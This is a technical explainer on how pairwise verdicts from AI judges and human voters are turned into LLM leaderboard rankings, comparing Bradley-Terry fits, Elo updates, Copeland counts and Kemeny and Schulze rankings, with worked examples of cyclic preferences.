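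Some procedures do the latter but still call the results Bradley-Terry scores. One uses a random walk that moves from item to item, more often towards the winner of a pair than towards the loser, and scores each item by how much time the walk spends there. This recovers the same scores if the Bradley-Terry model is true, but the results can differ if it is false. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) constructs win rates for which the walk ranks one item above another that has a larger win total. In the four-answer example, the walk gives scores of 1.32, 1.36, 1.18 and 0, which leaves the ranking unchanged but puts A almost level with B. A leaderboard that reports "Bradley-Terry scores" should therefore include the method used to compute them.

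### The closest additive model

When win rates are cyclic, answers have no true quality values for Bradley-Terry scores to estimate from noisy verdicts, though the scores are often read as such estimates. As verdicts accumulate, the scores instead approach those whose predicted win rates are closest to the true ones in Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026, *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*). Each pair counts in proportion to how often the judge compares it.

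Other definitions of "closest" give different scores. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) uses the scores whose differences have the smallest total squared distance from the observed log-odds. With four answers and all six pairs compared, that amounts to averaging each answer's log-odds over its opponents. In the example, the scores become 1.32, 1.60, 1.29 and 0. B gains most because its 90% against D is extreme on the log-odds scale. Both methods would give identical scores if the log-odds were additive, so a difference between their scores is a sign that the log-odds aren't additive.

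More verdicts make the approximation more precise but no closer to the judge's preferences. In the example, B leads A by 0.16 with a standard error of about 0.15, so the lead could easily be chance. With 1,000 comparisons per pair at the same win rates, the standard error would fall to about 0.05, and B's lead would be statistically significant even though the judge prefers A to B 70% of the time. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) makes a related point about Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. Its confidence intervals are narrow, but they don't guarantee how a model will do against opponents it hasn't met.

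The fit can still be a reasonable summary. Many sets of win probabilities would reproduce the observed win totals, and Hamilton and colleagues show that Bradley-Terry picks the one with the highest entropy, which is roughly the one that requires the fewest assumptions beyond those totals. The fit is a sensible choice for estimating how often an answer wins against this particular set of opponents, but a poor one for finding out which of two answers the judge prefers.

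Finite Bradley-Terry scores exist unless the items can be divided into two groups such that one group won every comparison between them. Butler and Whelan give this condition, which Ford proved in 1957. If an item never loses, raising its score always improves the fit, so no finite score maximizes the likelihood. A judge that compares each pair once and gives transitive verdicts therefore produces data that the model can't fit with finite scores.

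If the judge compares each pair in the four-answer example once and returns the majority verdict each time, D loses every comparison, so no finite fit exists. Butler and Whelan group items that are linked by chains of wins in both directions, fit scores within each group, and assign a probability of 1 to wins by a higher group over a lower one. A, B and C then form one group with equal scores, above D, so here the cycle does show in the output, as a three-way tie. A more common remedy is to add a small fraction of a win to both sides of every pair, which guarantees finite scores. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) develops such a penalised fit, including versions for ties and order effects.

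### Copies, baselines and unequal numbers of comparisons

The ranking depends on each answer's total wins, so it also depends on which other answers are in the pool. Suppose a developer adds an exact copy of one answer. The copy wins half its comparisons with the original and matches the original's results against every other answer. The design stays balanced, so the win counts again determine the ranking.

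| Pool | A | B | C | D | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original four | 175 | 190 | 170 | 65 | B, A, C, D |
| with a copy of A | 225 | 220 | 230 | 100 | C, A, B, D |
| with a copy of B | 245 | 240 | 200 | 75 | A, B, C, D |
| with a copy of C | 215 | 260 | 220 | 85 | B, C, A, D |
| with a copy of D | 240 | 280 | 250 | 115 | B, C, A, D |

Any of A, B and C can come first, depending on which answer is duplicated, even though the judge's verdicts on each pair stay the same. Duplicating D, which everyone ranks last, puts C above A because C beats D more often than A does.

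Under strong stochastic transitivity, duplicating opponents could never put the worse of two items ahead. If log-odds were additive, even the scores would stay the same. A ranking that changes when an opponent is duplicated therefore shows, as a cycle does, that the verdicts don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. The ranking can change this way even when the verdicts contain no cycle.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that the standard way of fitting rewards, which uses this likelihood, isn't robust to near-copies of an answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) splits robustness into two requirements. A near-copy should receive almost the same reward as the original, and adding it should barely change the other answers' rewards. In the example, a copy of D meets the first requirement exactly but fails the second. Relative to D, A's score falls from 1.25 to 1.14, while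 B's rises from 1.42 to 1.51 and C's from 1.20 to 1.23.

The survey also describes a weighted likelihood that is robust to copied answers if the judge's preferences change gradually as the answers change. In the example, if D and its copy each count half, their combined weight equals that of the original D, and all the scores return to what they were before the copy was added. The method needs a measure of how similar two answers are, and the result depends on that measure. The weighting corrects only the dependence on copies, so B still ranks above A.

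There is little evidence on how much copies matter in practice. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) expanded a simulated pool of eight agents to sixteen by adding clones, and found that several ranking algorithms generally made larger errors on the original eight. But the total number of comparisons stayed the same, so each agent received fewer, which would raise the errors by itself.

To avoid comparing every pair, many leaderboards compare each model only with one fixed baseline. This is the extreme case of dependence on the pool, because one opponent gets all the weight. If the baseline's win rate against itself counts as 50%, the example gives these rankings.

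| Baseline | Win rates against it | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A | C 60%, D 35%, B 30% | C, A, D, B |
| B | A 70%, C 30%, D 10% | A, B, C, D |
| C | B 70%, A 40%, D 20% | B, C, A, D |
| D | B 90%, C 80%, A 65% | B, C, A, D |

With A as the baseline, B ranks last, below an answer it beats 90% of the time. The data would not show this problem, because a single-baseline design never compares all three pairs of any triple. The data therefore can't contain a cycle, and Bradley-Terry scores always fit the win rates perfectly.

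Unequal numbers of comparisons can also change the ranking. Suppose the judge compares A and B 200 times instead of 100, at the same 70% win rate, and every other pair 100 times as before. The fit now gives more weight to A's win over B, and A moves into first place, about 0.18 ahead of B. The extra comparisons would only have made the scores more precise if the model were true, but it is false here, so the choice of which pair to compare more often determines which answer ranks first. This matters for any procedure that compares close or popular pairs more often than others.

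When the numbers of comparisons are unequal, Bradley-Terry rankings can also differ from rankings by plain win rate. Daynauth and colleagues compared the two on human votes. In a controlled data set of 11 models with about 500 comparisons each, the rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.98. In Chatbot Arena data, where models had between 954 and 30,416 comparisons, it was 0.91. Some of that difference is intended, because a model that has met mostly weak opponents has an inflated win rate, and Bradley-Terry corrects for this. But the correction relies on additive log-odds, so with cyclic data no one can tell from the scores how much of the difference is correction and how much is distortion.

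### Terms for ties and for the answer shown first

The basic model has no place for ties. The usual workaround counts a tie as half a win for each side, which Butler and Whelan say can work well for estimating strengths, although it violates the model's assumptions. Davidson (1970) instead added a parameter ν for how often ties occur. With πᵢ = e^βᵢ as before,

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ)),

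P(tie) = ν√(πᵢπⱼ) / (πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ)).

For a given ν, ties are most likely between items with equal scores. If we ignore ties, the odds that i beats j are still πᵢ to πⱼ.

Davidson's model removes the score compression that half-wins cause. Suppose X beats Y in 30 comparisons, loses 10 and ties 60. Counting each tie as half a win for each side gives 60 to 40, a score difference of 0.41. Davidson's model uses the 3 to 1 ratio among the decided comparisons, a difference of 1.10, and accounts for the ties through ν. This helps under the conservative rule, where an AI judge with strong position bias records many ties that would otherwise bunch its scores together.

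A similar term handles position bias. Davidson and Beaver (1977) multiplied the strength of the item shown first by a constant γ, so that

P(i beats j when i comes first) = γπᵢ / (γπᵢ + πⱼ).

In log-odds, this adds log γ to whichever answer comes first, as in the simple model of position bias described earlier. In the earlier example, averaging the two orders shrank an 80% preference to 65%, whereas fitting γ recovers the 80%. Fitting a single γ assumes that the bias is the same for every pair, which is doubtful given the large differences between individual questions. Butler and Whelan describe a version in which each item has one strength when it comes first and another when it comes second. Some models include both a tie parameter and an order term.

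Neither the tie term nor the order term removes the cycles that remain in a balanced design. In Davidson's model, the fitted scores match each item's expected points to its observed points, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie. An item's expected points against any opponent still rise with its score, so by the earlier argument the ranking is by total points. The order term also leaves the ranking by win totals unchanged if every pair appears equally often in both orders. Each parameter describes a habit that the judge shows on all pairs alike, so it can't represent a cycle, which is a disagreement between particular pairs.

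When a cycle arises because the judge always picks the answer shown first, a large order term γ accounts for all three verdicts, and A, B and C have equal scores.

Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, similarly recommend Davidson's tie model over counting ties as half-wins for AI judges. But they warn that both Davidson's model and Bradley-Terry fit a single set of scores to incompatible preferences, which can distort the ranking.

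### Xu and colleagues' leaderboard experiment

Xu and colleagues measured these effects on AlpacaEval, a leaderboard that ranks models by their win rate against a fixed baseline, GPT-4-Turbo. They used each of 20 models in turn as the baseline, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Only four of the models kept the same rank in all 20 rankings. On average, any two rankings agreed on the position of 61% of the models.

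This happened even though the model-level majorities contained no cycles. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their comparisons with each other, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. An additive model would therefore give GPT-4-Turbo 68% against Claude 3 Opus as well, but the judge gave it 72%. Small departures like this are enough to swap neighbouring models in the ranking when the baseline changes.

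Sampling error probably accounts for some of the instability. A win rate over 805 instructions has a standard error of up to about 1.8 percentage points, which could easily reorder models of nearly equal strength. Counting exact positions is also a strict test, because one model that moves up three places pushes three others down one place each. The 20% figure therefore shows that exact positions in a baseline ranking are unreliable, but not how much of the movement comes from intransitive preferences.

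The absence of cycles depended on averaging over calls. When Xu and colleagues used one randomly chosen call per comparison instead of averaging two calls in each order, a model-level cycle appeared in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. Over 50 repetitions, the average soft deviation of the model-level win rates was about a third higher than with full averaging.

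Their remedy is to have the judge compare every pair of models in a round robin, then fit a Bradley-Terry model to the verdicts. They also propose a Swiss-style tournament that needs fewer comparisons. They compared the resulting ranking with Chatbot Arena's September 2024 ranking, in the version that adjusts for answer style. The length-controlled rows adjust the AI judge's preferences to correct its bias towards long answers.

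| Ranking method | Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|
| fixed baseline | 81.4% | 63.2% |
| round robin with Bradley-Terry | 85.4% | 68.4% |
| fixed baseline, length-controlled | 95.0% | 82.1% |
| round robin with Bradley-Terry, length-controlled | 96.4% | 86.3% |

Kendall's correlation depends on how many pairs of models the two rankings order differently. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so if no ranks are tied, 82.1% means 17 disagreements and 86.3% means 13. The round robin therefore removed four disagreements, after length control had already removed 18. Xu and colleagues also found that using the judge's graded preferences gave a better ranking than rounding them to wins and losses, by two pairs without length control. The round robin consistently outperformed the fixed baseline when they repeated the comparison on random subsets of the models,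 so the evidence that it helps is stronger than the evidence for how much it helps.

The ranking improved because each model was compared with 19 opponents instead of one. Bradley-Terry's handling of cycles did not contribute, since the averaged majorities contained no cycles. The judge compared every pair on the same instructions, so the design was balanced, and ranking the models by average win rate would have given the same order and the same correlations without fitting a Bradley-Terry model.

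Chatbot Arena, the yardstick here, also fits a Bradley-Terry model to its votes, so any cycles in the human preferences disappear from its ranking too. Suppose human voters split on A, B, C and D exactly as the judge does in the four-answer example. With the same balanced design, both leaderboards would rank them B, A, C, D, and the correlation would be 100%, even though A won 70% of the human votes and 70% of the judge's verdicts between A and B.

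How serious this is depends on how cyclic the human votes are. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that human preferences may be non-transitive. Daynauth and colleagues applied a test by Kendall to Chatbot Arena votes and found the inconsistencies statistically insignificant. This is somewhat reassuring, but the test usually compares the number of circular triads with what random choices would produce, and votes that are far from random can still contain cycles among closely matched models. Daynauth and colleagues also found that Bradley-Terry kept the majority order in only 77% of the triples they checked in the same data, though it did better than Elo and the two other methods they tried.

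The agreement with Chatbot Arena is good evidence that the judge's average win rates order the models much as human votes do, but it doesn't show whether a ranking handles conflicting preferences well. Testing that would require comparing the ranking with the human majority on each pair of models, counting the majorities it contradicts, and noting how large they are.

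## Elo ratings and the order in which verdicts are processed

A Bradley-Terry fit uses all the verdicts at once, whereas the Elo system, which Arpad Elo designed for chess, takes them one at a time and adjusts two ratings after each. Updating after each game suits chess because players improve and decline, and they keep playing new games. The answers that an AI judge compares don't change, so the order in which a program processes the verdicts carries no information about the answers. The order still affects their ratings, and when the verdicts form a cycle, it can determine which answer ranks first.

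### The update rule as a gradient step

Before a comparison between i and j, the system computes i's expected score from the current ratings:

Eᵢ = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400)).

After the verdict, it updates both ratings:

Rᵢ ← Rᵢ + K(Sᵢ − Eᵢ) and Rⱼ ← Rⱼ − K(Sᵢ − Eᵢ).

Sᵢ is 1 if i wins, 0 if it loses and a half for a tie. The constant K, often 32, caps how many points one verdict can add to or subtract from a rating. A lead of 400 points means expected odds of 10 to 1.

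Elo uses the Bradley-Terry model in different units. If R = 173.7β, where 173.7 is 400/ln 10, then Eᵢ is the Bradley-Terry probability that i wins. The log-likelihood of a single verdict is Sᵢ log Eᵢ + (1 − Sᵢ) log(1 − Eᵢ), and its derivative with respect to βᵢ is Sᵢ − Eᵢ. Each Elo update is therefore one gradient step on the latest verdict's log-likelihood, with step size K/173.7, or about 0.18 when K is 32.

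### Why the ratings keep moving

With a fixed K, every win or loss moves the ratings, however accurate they already are. Cortez and Tossounian (2024), in *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems*, prove that under random results the ratings settle into a probability distribution instead of reaching fixed values. If the players have true skills, the typical error in the ratings shrinks in proportion to √K as K is reduced, so dividing K by four halves it. The gap between two ratings fluctuates with a standard deviation of about √(173.7K) points, which is 13 points for K = 1 and 75 for K = 32. A 75-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of 61%.

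Late verdicts also count for more than early ones. An early win raises an item's rating and therefore its expected score, so later wins add fewer points and later losses subtract more. For two evenly matched items at K = 32, each new verdict reduces the remaining influence of every earlier one by about 9%, so a verdict loses half its influence after about seven more. *HumorRank* (2026), a leaderboard for humour written by language models, calls this "late-winner bias".

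### Cyclic verdicts in different orders

Suppose A, B and C all start at 1500, K is 32, and the judge returns one cycle.

| Verdict processed | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 1516.0 | 1484.0 | 1500.0 |
| B beats C | 1516.0 | 1500.7 | 1483.3 |
| C beats A | 1498.5 | 1500.7 | 1500.8 |

C comes first and A last, although each answer has one win and one loss. A gained 16 points for its win but lost 17.5 for its defeat, because by then it was rated above C. If the program instead processes B beats C, then C beats A, then A beats B, A comes first with 1500.8. In all six possible orders of the three verdicts, the winner of the last one finishes first.

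These differences are under three points, but they grow with repetition. If the program keeps processing the three verdicts in the table's order, the ratings at the end of each round approach 1488.8 for A and 1505.6 for both B and C.

Order can affect the ratings more in the four-answer example, which has 600 verdicts. Suppose the program processes them pair by pair, starting with A–D, B–D and C–D. At K = 32, after a block of 100 verdicts on one pair, earlier verdicts have almost no effect on the rating gap between its two answers. The table assumes that each block ends at the gap its win rate implies, such as 147 points for 70%.

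| Last three blocks | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C–A, B–C, A–B | 1667 | 1520 | 1542 | 1271 |
| A–B, C–A, B–C | 1562 | 1657 | 1510 | 1271 |
| B–C, A–B, C–A | 1563 | 1534 | 1633 | 1271 |

Any of the three answers in the cycle can come first in the Elo ratings, depending on the order in which the verdicts are processed. The Bradley-Terry scores from the same verdicts, converted to Elo points with a mean of 1500, are 1550, 1578, 1540 and 1332.

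A script that loops over pairs produces such an order without anyone intending it. Random orders give less extreme results, but they are still unreliable. B leads A by 28 points in the Bradley-Terry fit, but the Elo gap between them varies by roughly 70 points across random orders, so A would finish above B in about a third of them.

Processing order is easy to confuse with position bias because both are called order effects. Position bias changes the verdicts themselves, so shuffling the verdicts does not correct it. Correcting it takes further calls to the judge with the answers swapped, and those calls do not remove late-winner bias. Processing order matters only after the judge has finished, so anyone who has the verdicts can recompute the ratings in another order without calling the judge again.

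*Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) had a language model choose between moral acts in 1,717 comparisons, and it separately records which act the prompt listed first and the sequence of Elo updates. A scheduler used the current ratings to select the next pairs, so a different sequence of updates would have led to different comparisons. Shuffling the verdicts can't undo this order effect.

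### What the remedies converge to

The usual remedy is to process the verdicts in many random orders and average the final ratings. In the pure cycle, the average over all six orders is exactly 1500 for each answer. In the four-answer example, the averages are close to the Bradley-Terry scores but slightly more spread out, because win rates change less with the rating gap when the gap is large. Averaging over 100 random orders would give B a lead over A of about 28 points, with a standard error of about 7.

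The effect of shrinking K depends on whether new verdicts keep arriving. If the set of verdicts is fixed and K approaches zero, the ratings hardly leave 1500 and the expected scores stay at one half. Each rating then becomes 1500 plus K times the difference between the item's wins and half its comparisons, so Elo reduces to counting wins. With K = 1, the 600 verdicts of the example move the ratings only about 40% of the way to the Bradley-Terry scores. If new verdicts keep arriving and K shrinks slowly enough, the ratings reach those scores. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) shows that the system has a unique fixed point even when preferences are intransitive, but that its location depends on how often each pair of items is compared. At that point the expected update of every rating is zero, which is also the condition that defines the Bradley-Terry fit.

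A joint fit computes the Bradley-Terry scores directly and has no K to choose. Glicko, a successor to Elo that also tracks the uncertainty of each rating, falls between Elo and a joint fit. It updates ratings from batches of matches within rating periods, as *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes. The order of verdicts within a batch doesn't affect the ratings, but the order of the batches can. If all three verdicts of the pure cycle fall in one batch, the answers' ratings stay equal.

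Averaging over all orders, letting K approach zero and fitting jointly thus all turn the pure cycle into a three-way tie, which a judge that picks winners at random would also produce on average. Suppose a judge compares each pair 1,000 times and always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The joint fit still gives every pair an even chance, so it is wrong about every pair even though it does not depend on processing order. Sensitivity to order cannot reliably identify cycles either, because transitive verdicts with similar fitted scores would make the ratings fluctuate about as much.

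A rating method can predict most results well while misrepresenting the few pairs that form a cycle. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) finds that results in real games don't follow a Bradley-Terry model with constant skills, yet Elo and similar systems predicted the next result better than more complex methods in chess, tennis, Go, StarCraft and other games. The extra weight on recent results may help in games where players' skills change.

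### Tests on language models

In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,000 games between two models with a set win probability, then repeatedly shuffled the results and recomputed the ratings from a start of 1400. The ratings were stable when the win probability was 0.6 or more. Near 0.5, ratings from a single order often failed to separate the models, and the average ratings took about 100 shuffles to stabilise. This happens because ratings keep fluctuating when K is fixed. A win rate of 51% implies a lead of only 7 points, but at K = 16 the gap after a single order varies by about 53 points. Boubdir and colleagues suggest that a model that does well on the first prompts may keep an advantage, but under the update rule that advantage fades.

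They also simulated three models in four scenarios, with games only between A and B and between B and C. The ratings matched the intended order in all four scenarios only with K = 16 and 100 shuffles. With K = 1 and 100 shuffles, the order was wrong in two scenarios. In one of them, A won 75% against B and B won 51% against C, but B finished 19 points below C. Boubdir and colleagues attribute this to the slow updates, which is plausible because B loses points to A from the start, while C falls only after B's lower rating has made C the favourite.

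The simulation can't test how Elo handles cycles, because A and C never played each other, although the paper presents the result as a failure of transitivity. A also finished above C in every configuration, and the errors were between neighbours of nearly equal strength.

In human votes on real models, ratings were again unstable for a close pair, two Dolly models that split the votes 51 to 49. There were 400 prompts and ties were excluded, so the standard error of that win rate is at least 2.5 percentage points. Shuffling the votes can give such a pair a stable ranking, but that ranking isn't evidence that one model is better.

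Daynauth and colleagues compared Elo with Bradley-Terry, Glicko and a Markov-chain method (a version of the random walk described earlier). They counted how many triples kept their majority order in the ranking. They also fitted each method to three quarters of the votes and used an F1 score, where 1 is perfect, to measure how well it predicted wins in the rest.

| Method | Order kept, Chatbot Arena | Order kept, controlled data | F1, Chatbot Arena | F1, controlled data |
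|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Bradley-Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51.4% | 51.7% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

Cycles can't explain most of the lost order. In the controlled data, 19 of the 165 possible triples of the 11 models were circular, too few to account for losses above 40%. With about 50 votes per pair, many majorities were probably narrow.

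Elo's better predictions on Chatbot Arena are surprising, since Elo only approximates the fit that Bradley-Terry computes exactly. Daynauth and colleagues say that Bradley-Terry overestimated strong models such as GPT-4-Turbo. But the fit makes each model's predicted total wins equal its actual total, so on a random split it shouldn't overestimate a model overall. The cause may be particular pairings or how they ran the fit, so the 0.82 is weak evidence against Bradley-Terry.

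The controlled data give clearer evidence of Elo's instability. Because the design is nearly balanced, a good method should rank the models almost as plain win rates do. Elo's rank correlation with the win rates was 0.91, compared with 0.98 to 0.99 for the other three methods.

Daynauth and colleagues also dispute that shuffling fixes the problem. They ran Elo twice at K = 25, each time with 10,000 permutations of the controlled data, and the two runs ranked Llama-2-7B-Chat and StableLM-Zephyr-3B in opposite orders. Each model's rating moved by 12 to 15 points between the runs. Averages over 10,000 orders should differ far less. Boubdir and colleagues report standard errors of about 3 points for 100 shuffles at K = 16, which implies a standard error of less than half a point for 10,000 shuffles at K = 25. So the reported ratings were probably not averages over all the permutations, and the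 experiment doesn't show that averaging fails.

*HumorRank* computed Elo ratings from 10,800 matches processed in different shuffled orders. Across orders, the standard deviation of a model's final rating was 29.5 points on average and 37.5 at most. The published ratings are averaged over shuffled orders, so they have less of this error than ratings from a single order.

### Elo-type leaderboards in 2026

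Some recent work still updates ratings one verdict at a time. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), which rates AI research agents from their recorded results, uses K = 32 and averages over 4,000 permutations. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* applies its updates once, in the order of selection, with about 15 comparisons per act. At K = 32, 15 comparisons with similar opponents move a rating only about halfway from its starting value to the value where it would settle. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) began with Elo ratings from AI evaluators and added a Bradley-Terry fit because it doesn't depend on update order.

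"Elo" can also refer only to the scale. EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence, publishes an "Elo Score" based on pairwise comparisons by Claude Sonnet 3.7, but the label alone doesn't specify how the verdicts become a number. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the method for GDPval-AA v2.1, a leaderboard of AI agents on 220 professional tasks. The leaderboard's Elo is a Bradley-Terry rating fitted by maximum likelihood to all comparisons, with ties counted as half-wins and one DeepSeek model fixed at 1600. Processing order therefore doesn't affect the final fit.

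Other choices in GDPval-AA matter if the verdicts are cyclic. After a balanced first stage, the system mostly pairs models with similar ratings, so some pairs get more comparisons than others. This can change which model ranks first, as the extra A–B comparisons did in the earlier example. One judge, drawn from GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, decides each comparison. If the judges apply different criteria, their pooled majorities can contain a cycle even when each judge is transitive, as with Condorcet's voters. Artificial Analysis computes its confidence intervals with a sandwich estimator, which can remain valid when the statistical model is wrong, but even then the intervals cover only that model's best-fitting scores.

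For AA-Briefcase v1.1, a test on long business projects, Artificial Analysis replaced the plain Bradley-Terry fit with Crowd-BT, which adds a parameter for the quality of the verdicts. The ratings shifted, but the ranking stayed largely the same. The parameter allows for unreliable verdicts, but the model still gives each submission a single score, so it can't reproduce a cycle.

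## Counting wins, and removing verdicts to break cycles

Bradley-Terry fitting and Elo updates both turn cyclic verdicts into an ordinary-looking list of scores. Two other approaches make cycles more visible. One is to count how many opponents each answer beats, which often leaves the answers in a cycle tied. The other is to look for the ranking that contradicts the fewest verdicts and discard the verdicts it contradicts.

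### Copeland scores and the top cycle

An answer's Copeland score is the number of opponents it beats in a majority of comparisons, plus half a point for each even split. Its win total is the sum of its win rates.

| | Win total | Copeland score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.75 | 2 |
| B | 1.90 | 2 |
| C | 1.70 | 2 |
| D | 0.65 | 0 |

Copeland scoring gives A, B and C the same score, so the cycle appears as a tie. If no pair splits evenly, four answers without a cycle always score 3, 2, 1 and 0, so a repeated score means the majorities contain a cycle. Li, Qin and Sheng (2025), in *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input*, describe the same pattern on another scale. They had Google's Gemini compare research articles in both presentation orders, scored a win as 1 and a loss as −1, and averaged the two orders. On that scale, N articles without any contradictions score N−1,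 N−3 and so on down to −(N−1). The four answers in the example would score 1, 1, 1 and −3.

A Condorcet winner is an item that beats every other item in a majority of their comparisons. The example has none. If one exists, it has the highest Copeland score, but it may not have the highest win total. If 11 of C's 60 wins over A had gone to A instead, A would beat C by 51 to 49 and be the Condorcet winner. B would still have the highest win total, 1.90 to A's 1.86, and Bradley-Terry would also rank B first.

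When there is no Condorcet winner, the top cycle takes its place. This is the smallest set of items whose members all beat everything outside the set. If no pair splits evenly, the Copeland scores are enough to find it. With the n items sorted from highest score to lowest, the top cycle is the first k items, where k is the smallest number for which the top k scores add up to k(k−1)/2 + k(n−k). The first term is the number of points the k items win from one another, and the second is the number they win by beating everything else. In the example, the top one, two and three scores add up to 2, 4 and 6. The formula gives 3, 5 and 6, so the two match first at k = 3, and the top cycle is A, B and C.

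A single wrong verdict can make the top cycle useless. Suppose a judge compares every pair of eight answers correctly, except that it picks the worst answer over the best. All eight answers now belong to the top cycle. The Copeland scores hardly change. The best answer drops from 7 to 6, tying with the second, and the worst rises from 0 to 1, tying with the seventh.

### When ignoring margins helps

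In Copeland scoring, a majority of 51 to 49 counts as much as one of 90 to 10. This helps when the margins are unreliable but the majorities are sound. In the simple model of position bias described earlier, averaging both presentation orders shrinks preferences but never reverses them, so the Copeland scores stay the same.

Weak opponents also have less influence. Adding a copy of D gives A, B and C one more point each, so their order stays the same, whereas the same copy put C above A under Bradley-Terry. Copying an answer in the cycle can still change the order. A copy of A gives C another win and B another loss, so C comes first with 3 points.

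Copeland scoring wastes data when two answers have slightly different win rates against many opponents. Suppose X beats each of ten opponents 70% of the time and Y beats each of them 65% of the time. If log-odds are additive, X beats Y about 56% of the time. With 100 comparisons per pair, X and Y almost always win all ten majorities, so their Copeland order depends on the 100 verdicts between them, which put X ahead only about 85% of the time. Win totals also include the 2,000 verdicts against the ten opponents, and they put X ahead more than 99% of the time.

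Copeland scores also jump when a narrow majority reverses. The 11 verdicts that made A the Condorcet winner turn a three-way tie into scores of 3, 2 and 1, although they change the win totals of A and C by only 0.11 each.

### What win totals guarantee

*Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah and Wainwright, 2015) gives a guarantee for win totals that holds for any win rates, cyclic or not. The paper calls its method Copeland counting, but the method ranks items by win total, the number of comparisons each item won. This matches the usual Copeland count when the judge compares each pair only once.

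Shah and Wainwright define an item's true score as its probability of beating an item drawn at random from the pool. Suppose the judge compares every pair of n items r times, and let Δ be the gap in true score between the k-th and the next item. Counting wins then finds the top k items with an error probability of at most 1/n¹⁴ if

Δ ≥ 8√(log n / (nr)).

If the gap may be as small as one seventh of the square root, every method errs at least one time in seven for some set of win rates. Counting is therefore optimal up to a constant, but the two thresholds differ by a factor of 56, which means a factor of about 3,100 in the number of comparisons. In the example, the formula requires about 15,800 comparisons per pair to guarantee that B comes first, although B's lead over A would already exceed three standard errors with 1,000.

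Shah and Wainwright define the true order as the ranking by true win totals, so the guarantee can cover cyclic win rates. The guarantee is only that the observed win totals will rank the items in that order, which in the example puts B ahead of A.

Shah and Wainwright also tested counting on simulated data with 500 items. In one test, 499 items followed a Bradley-Terry model, while the last always beat the first quarter of the items and lost to the rest. Counting found the top 125 items in every trial, but Spectral MLE, an algorithm that Chen and Suh designed for Bradley-Terry data, did not. Every pair had the same number of comparisons, so an exact Bradley-Terry fit would have ranked the items as counting did. Spectral MLE's failure must therefore come from the way it estimates the scores rather than from the Bradley-Terry model. Counting also made fewer errors than Spectral MLE on three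 sets of comparisons by crowd workers, who judged distances between cities, the pitch of piano keys and the number of spelling mistakes.

### The ranking that contradicts the fewest verdicts

The Kemeny ranking is the order that contradicts the fewest individual verdicts. If 70 verdicts favour A over B and 30 favour B over A, ranking A above B contradicts 30 verdicts and ranking B above A contradicts 70. The table gives the totals for the three rankings that contradict only one majority, and for the Bradley-Terry ranking.

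| Ranking | Majorities contradicted | Verdicts contradicted, of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | C over A | 185 |
| B, C, A, D | A over B | 205 |
| C, A, B, D | B over C | 205 |
| B, A, C, D (Bradley-Terry) | A over B, C over A | 225 |

The Kemeny ranking is A, B, C, D, because C's majority over A is the narrowest in the cycle. A simpler version counts contradicted majorities and ignores their size, so the first three rankings tie.

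A feedback arc set is a set of arrows whose removal leaves a graph with no cycles. *Faster FAST(Feedback Arc Set in Tournaments)* (2009) explains that finding the smallest such set is equivalent to finding the order with the fewest backward arrows. Whatever the order, every circular triad contains at least one backward arrow, so if a graph has five circular triads that share no pair, any ranking contradicts at least five majorities.

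Bradley-Terry ranks B above A only because of D. Without D, the win totals are 1.10 for A, 1.00 for B and 0.90 for C, and Bradley-Terry also ranks them A, B, C. The Kemeny ranking always places the top cycle above the other items, so results against those items can't affect the order within the cycle.

This difference comes from two assumptions about errors. If the judge is equally likely to err on every pair, the Kemeny ranking is the most likely true order. Huang and colleagues derive a version of this result for passes without cycles. Under that assumption, B's 90 wins over D show only that B is better than D. Bradley-Terry assumes that errors become rarer as the gap in quality widens, so the same 90 wins also show that B is far better than D, and therefore probably better than A, which won only 65. AI judges err more on close pairs, which generally favours the Bradley-Terry assumption,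 but in this example it leads to the wrong prediction about A and B.

Copies can change the Kemeny ranking too. Adding one copy of A doubles the penalty for contradicting C's majority over A, so the ranking C, A, B, D ties with A, B, C, D. Adding a second copy puts C first.

The Schulze method avoids this problem by comparing chains of majorities. A chain is as strong as its weakest majority, and X ranks above Y if the strongest chain from X to Y is stronger than the strongest chain from Y to X. In the example, A beats B directly with 70%, while the chain from B to A through C has a strength of 60%. The same comparison puts both A and B above C, so the ranking is A, B, C, D. A chain through a copy is no stronger than one through the original, so copies don't change this order.

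### Exact solutions and shortcuts

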